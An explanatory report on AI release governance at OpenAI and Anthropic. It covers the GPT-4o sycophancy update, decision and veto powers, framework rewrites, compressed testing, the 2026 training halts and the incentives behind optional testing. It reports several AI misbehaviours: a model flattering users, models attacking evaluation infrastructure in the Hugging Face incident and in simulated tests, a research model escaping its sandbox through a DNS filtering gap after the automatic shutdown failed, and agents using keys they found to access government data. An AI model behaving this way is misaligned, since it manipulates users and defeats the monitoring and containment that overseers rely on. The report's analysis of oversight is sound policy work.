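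David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had resigned by early October. He argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson led transparency work on the safety team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), so his launch reports were probably public reports rather than the committee's own papers.

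Outsiders could check some of the evidence. OpenAI repeated its release simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data. An external evaluator with access to a new model could therefore roughly estimate how it will behave without seeing users' private conversations or relying on the company's summary.

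### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of what reviewers knew before the launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not track sycophancy, so the failure occurred in the company's ordinary launch review.

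The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI later concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI collected several kinds of evidence. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, measured personality as well as skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations mostly looked for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that the company could compare it with the old one. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check".

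OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the process did not yet include their work.

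OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague sense of unease, and it launched the GPT‑4o update because users had reacted well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

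The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call. The favourable results were also less independent than they looked, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A good result could show that users liked the responses, but not that the responses were good for them.

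It is harder to say how much weight reviewers should give this kind of unease in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often its expert testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they often have, blocking a launch every time would delay many harmless updates. It may be better to investigate a vague warning before deciding whether to launch, much as a deep dive does for dangerous abilities. A few days of testing how GPT-4o responded to users' bad ideas would probably have revealed the problem.

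Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating bad behaviour, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. Previously, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) mainly to track progress. Qualitative evidence can now be enough to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to explain known limitations even when announcing small updates. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

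## Who decides on release, and who can overrule

Some testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, but the A/B tests looked good, so someone at OpenAI had to decide which evidence to trust. For the most severe risks, OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing who makes that decision. At OpenAI it is the chief executive or their designee, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive together with one other employee. The companies differ more in who can overrule these decision-makers.

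| Company | Who appoints the reviewers | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who can change the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Company leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive names | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
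| Anthropic | Unclear | In-house experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No set procedure, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some reports | The board, in consultation with the trust |
| Google DeepMind (2025 policy) | Unclear | Unclear | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning level | Unclear | Unclear |
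| Microsoft (2025 policy) | Unclear | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Unclear, beyond general board oversight | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes |
| Meta (2025 policy) | Unclear | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |

Google DeepMind's councils approve a plan for dealing with a risky model, but a council could accept the safeguards and leave the launch decision to someone else. xAI said in 2025 that it intended to assign owners to individual risks, but those owners may not be able to stop a launch.

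### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

The rule against filibusters is defensible because, without it, the group could block a launch just by not finishing its review, and would never have to justify doing so. Some safety decisions, such as withdrawing a model, also can't wait for a meeting. But OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the group handles a report quickly and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The rule also isn't limited to emergencies, so an executive could use it to launch a model before the group has seen the results of a deep dive.

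OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, and appoints its members for one-year terms. OpenAI presents these terms as a way to bring in fresh perspectives while keeping some experienced people. They may well do that, but a member who keeps recommending against launches may not be reappointed. One protection is that OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, so directors can find evidence that an executive overruled the group.

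The Safety Advisory Group's role also has less legal backing than it might seem. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, but the campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that only the older Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI could probably weaken the Safety Advisory Group without breaching the newer framework.

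### The board's power to delay

OpenAI made the Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until their safety concerns are resolved. This power is much like a veto if the directors also decide when those concerns are resolved. Under the 2025 framework, the board can also reverse a decision or order a different course.

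When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. The safety and security committee stayed with the nonprofit, where its duty is to the mission alone.

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, found it encouraging but wanted to know when and why the committee had acted. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the committee stopped a dangerous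 launch or waited a few days for a missing test.

The campaign group's report of September 2026 also raised doubts about the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second such director within a year of the restructuring but had not done so after ten months. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI had not published the contract terms that define a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders couldn't tell which decisions the committee has the right to approve.

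Not For Private Gain describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so its criticism is to be expected, but most of these points are factual, and OpenAI could easily correct any that were wrong. The lack of staff is probably the most serious problem, because a part-time director without assistants depends on executives to say what needs attention.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can go wrong in testing before directors have a release to approve. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the models to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Directors can't use a power to delay releases against danger from a test they haven't heard about, and it isn't publicly known whether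 anyone told the committee about these events at the time. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

Directors with full legal authority can also lose a dispute with their own company. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the right to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, joined the reformed Safety and Security Committee in 2024.

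Delaying a launch is far less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, and Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI accepts short delays with little resistance. Blocking an important model indefinitely would be harder, and a committee that wanted to do so would probably need the staff and investor support that the 2023 board lacked.

### Anthropic's executives, board and trust

Anthropic relies less on a committee than on its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment.

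Anthropic does not specify who appoints the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve a release, the officer can block it. That power would be much weaker if the chief executive could replace the officer.

The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of breaches. This gives one person a lot of power over the policy, and Anthropic has added some checks. Staff can report a breach to an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, they must also be able to report it to a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

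The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, which should help them notice objections the executives rejected. They have to approve a report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The trust is a body of outsiders whose job is to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the trustees at the time as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval of the reviewers. Anthropic also gave the trustees the right to choose a growing share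 of its board, eventually a majority, when it announced the trust in 2023.

The trustees can commission an outside critique and, over some years, change who supervises the chief executive, but the policy ordinarily gives them no way to stop an imminent launch. OpenAI's committee can delay a launch, but most of its members also sit on the company's board.

Anthropic's Risk Reports follow the calendar, so its board and trust also see risks on a different schedule from model releases. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any already analysed. If staff start using a powerful model between reports, the next report has to explain how the company decided to allow this and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

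Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. They consider this a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Directors would then decide whether to launch the model, rather than reading a report after the launch.

Anthropic's employees are another check. The company used to promise that all staff with regular clearance would see unredacted Risk Reports. In July 2026 it reduced this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest, because some information had become too sensitive to share widely. It would still be hard to keep 200 people quiet about a misleading report.

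### How oversight scored in a comparison of twelve companies

Few companies describe these powers in as much detail as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

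The median score for risk governance, which covers decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Of the four areas in the study, governance had the widest gap between these two scores. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI are still under development. If so, weak oversight is one of the easier problems to fix.

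Companies did especially badly on having a senior executive dedicated to risk, with a median score of zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Most companies left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

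The scores are based on documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. A company could score well even if its risk officer never objected to anything. The two delays that Kolter described would add nothing to OpenAI's score, because they are not in its framework.

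The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, and they took their benchmark from a framework that one of them helped write. Other experts might weight the criteria differently. The results are a year old, so they don't reflect Anthropic's later rewrite of its policy.

### Overruling by changing the rules

An executive who overrules a safety committee has to do it openly, at least inside the company, but changing the rule the committee applies can have the same effect without any disagreement on record. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They warn that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

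Changing the rules at Anthropic is harder than approving a release because the board has to agree, while OpenAI's leadership decides both. In 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would approve a new integrated framework for launches. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, however, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on proposed changes and leadership then decides, with no separate step for the committee to approve them.

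Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had publicly committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but stricter measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company now commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations, for instance when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also publishes a nonbinding list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

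Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The other justification, more directly about testing, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold. As Williams and Freund explain, reaching one could lead to very expensive protections or even a pause.

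By then the threshold for automated AI research was already difficult to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confirming this was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this requirement. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

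Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and the old policy had an exception for when competitors had weaker safeguards. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also saw a drawback in losing the promise to pause. If Anthropic had broken it, the company would have faced public scrutiny and possibly regulators. It will probably get much less attention if it admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead.

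In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly to criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. He listed choices that had been commercially costly, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's AI safety law when AI regulation was unpopular.

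Those choices are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They do less to justify dropping the commitment, because a commitment matters most when the people in charge would rather not keep it. Amodei is also one of the two people who gained discretion from the change. The case for flexibility is stronger for technical details, such as the exact list of security controls, which go out of date.

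Later events fit the idea that a company will more readily admit to crossing a threshold if the consequences are lighter. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, if automation is a plausible cause. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have meant a pause. But AI research had also sped up by then, so Anthropic might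 have made the announcement even under that policy.

The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The difference could affect whether outsiders must check the company's work. Anthropic must get an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one the company has concluded crosses the threshold. If Anthropic expects only future models to cross it, this requirement may not apply yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who approves the reports, also interprets the policy and so has a large say in when outsiders must review them. The trust can still ask for a review, and METR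 has already done one voluntarily.

OpenAI was under more pressure when it changed its framework. In the 2025 version, it committed to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But when OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, it had already concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold.

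OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, and designated Astra as Critical four days later, before it had updated the framework. The company has since released Astra.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The company listed protections for Astra, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, and could argue that this list specified the safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised them when it should have had a standard ready. OpenAI did slow down, and safeguards designed for a real model may well suit it better than ones imagined sixteen months earlier. But the rule contained no minimum standard, so the leaders who wanted to release Astra could also decide what was enough to end the halt. If OpenAI had set the standard in 2025, the Safety Advisory Group could have checked Astra's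 safeguards against it.

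## Deadlines, competition and the time left for testing

A committee's authority also depends on how much time it has. Reviewers who see a worrying result two months before a planned launch can ask for more tests, but if they see it two days before, they have to either accept the risk or delay the launch.

### Why testing absorbs the delay

Suppose a company plans ten weeks of training, four weeks of testing and a launch at the end of week 14. Training can easily overrun, because hardware fails or the model performs worse than expected and needs more work. If training takes 13 weeks, 30% longer than planned, and the launch date doesn't change, testing shrinks by 75%, from four weeks to one.

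The launch date is usually the hardest part of the plan to change. The company may have booked an event, promised the model to customers or timed the launch around a rival's. Cutting testing short is also less visible than launching late. Few people outside the testing team notice it, and nobody knows what further testing would have found.

When time is short, automated evaluations usually still go ahead because they can run overnight. Laboratory studies, human red-teaming and external evaluations take longer, so teams are more likely to cut or shorten them, even though they show whether the automated scores are meaningful. A short test period can also leave too little time to fix the problems that testing finds. If fixing and retesting a weakness in the safeguards takes two weeks, a team with only one week can't finish before launch.

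### From months to days

GPT-4o is the best-known case of a launch date limiting the time for testing. OpenAI unveiled it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Employees had expected the model to pass, so the episode is better evidence that the process was weak than that the release was dangerous.

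In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that some staff and outside groups had days to evaluate models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods.

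Both newspapers relied mainly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI did not deny that tests had become shorter. Its explanation is reasonable for tests that staff already know how to run, since a program can grade in an hour what might take people a week. It is less convincing for abilities nobody has thought to test for. The GPT-4 testers needed time to explore the model, and automation shortens that work much less.

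In the Preparedness Framework it published the same month, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it give models new abilities with less training, so it could release better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It also reported that, even without safeguards, its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. If that was right, a rushed test in early 2025 was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, which can't be said of a rushed test of Astra.

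### How long Astra's tests took

OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level describes the tests in some detail but doesn't say how long they took, though the dates give a rough idea. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026, and on 1 September, 25 days later, it declared its safeguards good enough for release. Customers were using the model by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for it was straining OpenAI's computing capacity.

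The benchmark results show why extra testing time can be valuable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so staff built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra also did well on this version, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. With only a few days for testing, the reviewers might have seen only the perfect score, without knowing whether the model had memorized the answers.

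Staff also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs that simulated the original test environment. Astra never did. These results helped OpenAI argue that Astra was safe to release, so the extra time benefited both those who wanted to launch and those who were worried.

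Even so, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient while a new round of red-teaming was still under way. Astra may also have had more time than an ordinary model. OpenAI had not set a launch date when it slowed Astra's development in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, so the testers had no public deadline to meet. Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. For example, David Robinson complained about rushed launches, and executives insisted before the Hugging Face breach that tests move quickly.

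### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Competition can affect the standard a model has to meet as well as the date. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area, such as biology, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
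- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the harm that OpenAI's own model adds to what is already possible. If everyone who wanted help with a cyberattack could get it from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent very little harm but still hinder people who defend computer systems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder these defenders more than it ultimately intends.

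But if only 200 of those people can find and run the rival's model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI would help the other 800. OpenAI's products are well known and easy to use, so this difference could be large. The two models may also differ in ability, because "High" is a minimum. A model that barely reaches it is much less useful to an attacker than one close to Critical.

The clause attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Another is that the least careful company sets the minimum. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the worst in the industry. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it mostly ensures that OpenAI's own safeguards won't be the weakest.

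The clause is easiest to defend when a rival has published a model's weights and many people have downloaded them, because nobody can recall those copies. The case for it is much weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers and could fix the safeguards next month.

A rival's conduct can also influence OpenAI without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge publicly doesn't extend to these ordinary judgements, so outsiders might never learn that a competitor's weak safeguards had decided a close case.

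OpenAI must still run its capability tests on every covered model. But the clause could reduce the testing of safeguards, because weaker requirements need less evidence. OpenAI did not publicly rely on the clause for Astra. In its announcement, OpenAI argued that Astra's own protections were good enough, and it did not mention rivals' models.

### The halts of 2026

If deadlines always won, OpenAI would have kept working through the summer of 2026. Instead, it interrupted its most valuable research several times.

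| When | What prompted it | What stopped | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | The Hugging Face breach | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Staff reviewed each kind of work before it resumed |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The breach and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
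| From 7 August | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI released Astra in September |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work resumed with live internet access blocked |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to frontier research but gives no figure. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the August pause was only partial, since smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

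The September halt was broader. A research model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to start a fresh run rather than resume training that model.

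OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it, but detection did little good while the run kept going. More time before the run might have exposed both faults if someone had used it to attack the filter and try out the shutdown.

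A halt can stop testers' work too, so it doesn't automatically give them more time. The September pause covered evaluations of OpenAI's most capable models. In August, many tasks involving Astra had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. If a company stops testing for 11 days and keeps the launch date, testers lose 11 days.

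### Who ordered the halts

In its accounts of the August and September pauses, OpenAI writes that "we" paused the work and doesn't name the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Either body may have recommended the pauses, or executives may have acted on their own, as the framework allows. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will accept expensive delays, but they don't show that its committees can impose them.

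The slowdown of 7 August comes closest to the process OpenAI designed. Staff ran evaluations, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out the Critical level, and stricter controls followed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. Astra had not harmed anyone and had no part in the Hugging Face breach. But the breach had happened only weeks earlier, and it's hard to know whether executives would have responded as firmly to the same test results without it.

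The September halt followed an escape, and OpenAI announced it under heavy public scrutiny. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed several other incidents, including one in which agents used keys they found online to access Census Bureau data. A Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach had already begun. Outside pressure could have contributed to the decision, although OpenAI's report attributes the halt to the escape.

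OpenAI has changed its rule for pausing suspicious activity since the breach, which may matter more than who ordered a particular pause. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they now alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule makes stopping the default, unlike the staff advice in June to let the suspicious activity continue, and nobody has to wait for a committee to meet. The rule depends on a working way to stop the run, which OpenAI did not have on 20 September.

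### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) that it monitors. If the monitored work used 30% of a company's computing power, the monitoring would add 6% of the total, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement. OpenAI limits the computing power needed by using its more compute-intensive automated investigators only on what the simple token-level detectors flag.

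Monitoring makes each test safer, but with a fixed budget and an overhead of 20%, a testing team can run only about 83% as many tests as before (1 divided by 1.2). Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments, which it considered the most dangerous, and did not monitor some other runs that used tools.

OpenAI could use the extra computing power that monitoring requires for other things. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, eWeek reports, so OpenAI has to absorb it. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A team that could switch monitoring off to meet a deadline would have good commercial reasons to do so, which is an argument for OpenAI's decision to make monitoring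 compulsory.

### Pausing while rivals continue

Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but the disagreement shows the commercial risk a company takes when it pauses alone. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult. Public support from Altman and Dario Amodei for slower development has also helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

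OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can tolerate a short halt. Astra was on sale within four weeks of the August pause being announced. A six-month halt would be much harder to tolerate, because a competitor could release one or more new models in that time.

### Share sales and executive pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are both heading towards stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Investors may make it harder for them to delay releases. Critics have long worried about financial pressure on OpenAI. In April 2025, 12 former employees argued in a court brief that the company's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety.

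The directors' duty to set stockholders' interests aside in safety and security decisions offers some protection, but it may not cover the choice of a launch date. If the date counts as an ordinary business decision, financial considerations could already have determined how much time the testers get by the time any director considers safety.

A stock market listing also brings more disclosure, as Anthropic's filing about its AI research threshold showed. US rules generally require listed companies to describe their main risks and how they pay their top executives, so investors and the public could check whether bonuses depend on revenue or on launching by a certain date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no rule against paying the people who approve a release based on whether it launches.

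## When a bad result discourages testing

Employees whose bonuses depend on an on-time launch stand to lose from a bad test result, as do those who just want to finish the project. Some tests are compulsory, but others are optional, such as an extra week of red-teaming or a laboratory study to follow up a borderline score. Whether staff run the optional tests depends partly on how much they would lose from a bad result.

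### The arithmetic of an optional test

Suppose a team is considering an extra test that costs c. The model has a serious flaw with probability p, and if it does, the test finds the flaw with probability d. If the test finds the flaw, the committee holds the model back for repairs, and the delay costs the team D. If nobody finds the flaw, the model launches and the team eventually suffers a loss L from emergency repairs, lost customers and blame.

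The test makes a difference only if the flaw exists and the test finds it, which happens with probability p × d. The team then pays D instead of L. It therefore gains from testing only if

p × d × (L − D) > c

Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of existing, a test finds it 80% of the time if it exists, an undetected flaw costs $30 million and the test costs $1 million. If a finding causes a $10 million delay, the test saves the team an average of 0.08 × $20 million, or $1.6 million. That is more than the test costs, so the team runs it. If a stricter committee imposes a $25 million delay for the same finding, the average saving drops to $0.4 million and the team skips the test. Testing stops being worthwhile for the team when the delay costs more than $17.5 million.

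A stricter committee would deal with a flaw more thoroughly, but it never hears about the flaw if the team doesn't test for it. If delaying the release would hurt the team more than the flaw would, the team would turn down even a free test.

L is only the team's share of the damage. If the flaw would do $300 million of harm in total, the test would be worth about $21 million to society, even with the longer delay.

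### Holding back untested models

The example so far assumes that an untested model can launch. Now suppose the committee holds back any model that hasn't had the test, and missing the launch costs the team $40 million (call this B). Testing costs c + p × d × D, which is $3 million even with the $25 million delay. That is less than B, so the team tests. If missing results block a launch as well as bad ones, strictness compels testing instead of deterring it.

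Both defaults can apply to the same model. At OpenAI, the automated evaluations are required, but a deep dive happens only if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it or staff volunteer to do it. A team thinking of volunteering is in the position described in the first example.

A rule against untested models requires the team to run a test, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose the team could satisfy the committee with a weak test that costs $0.1 million and finds the flaw only 10% of the time. The table compares the team's average total cost for each choice, including the cost of any undetected flaw.

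| Choice | If a finding costs $10m | If a finding costs $25m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test, and the model launches | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| No test, and the committee holds the model back | $40m | $40m |
| Weak test | $2.9m | $3.05m |
| Thorough test | $2.4m | $3.6m |

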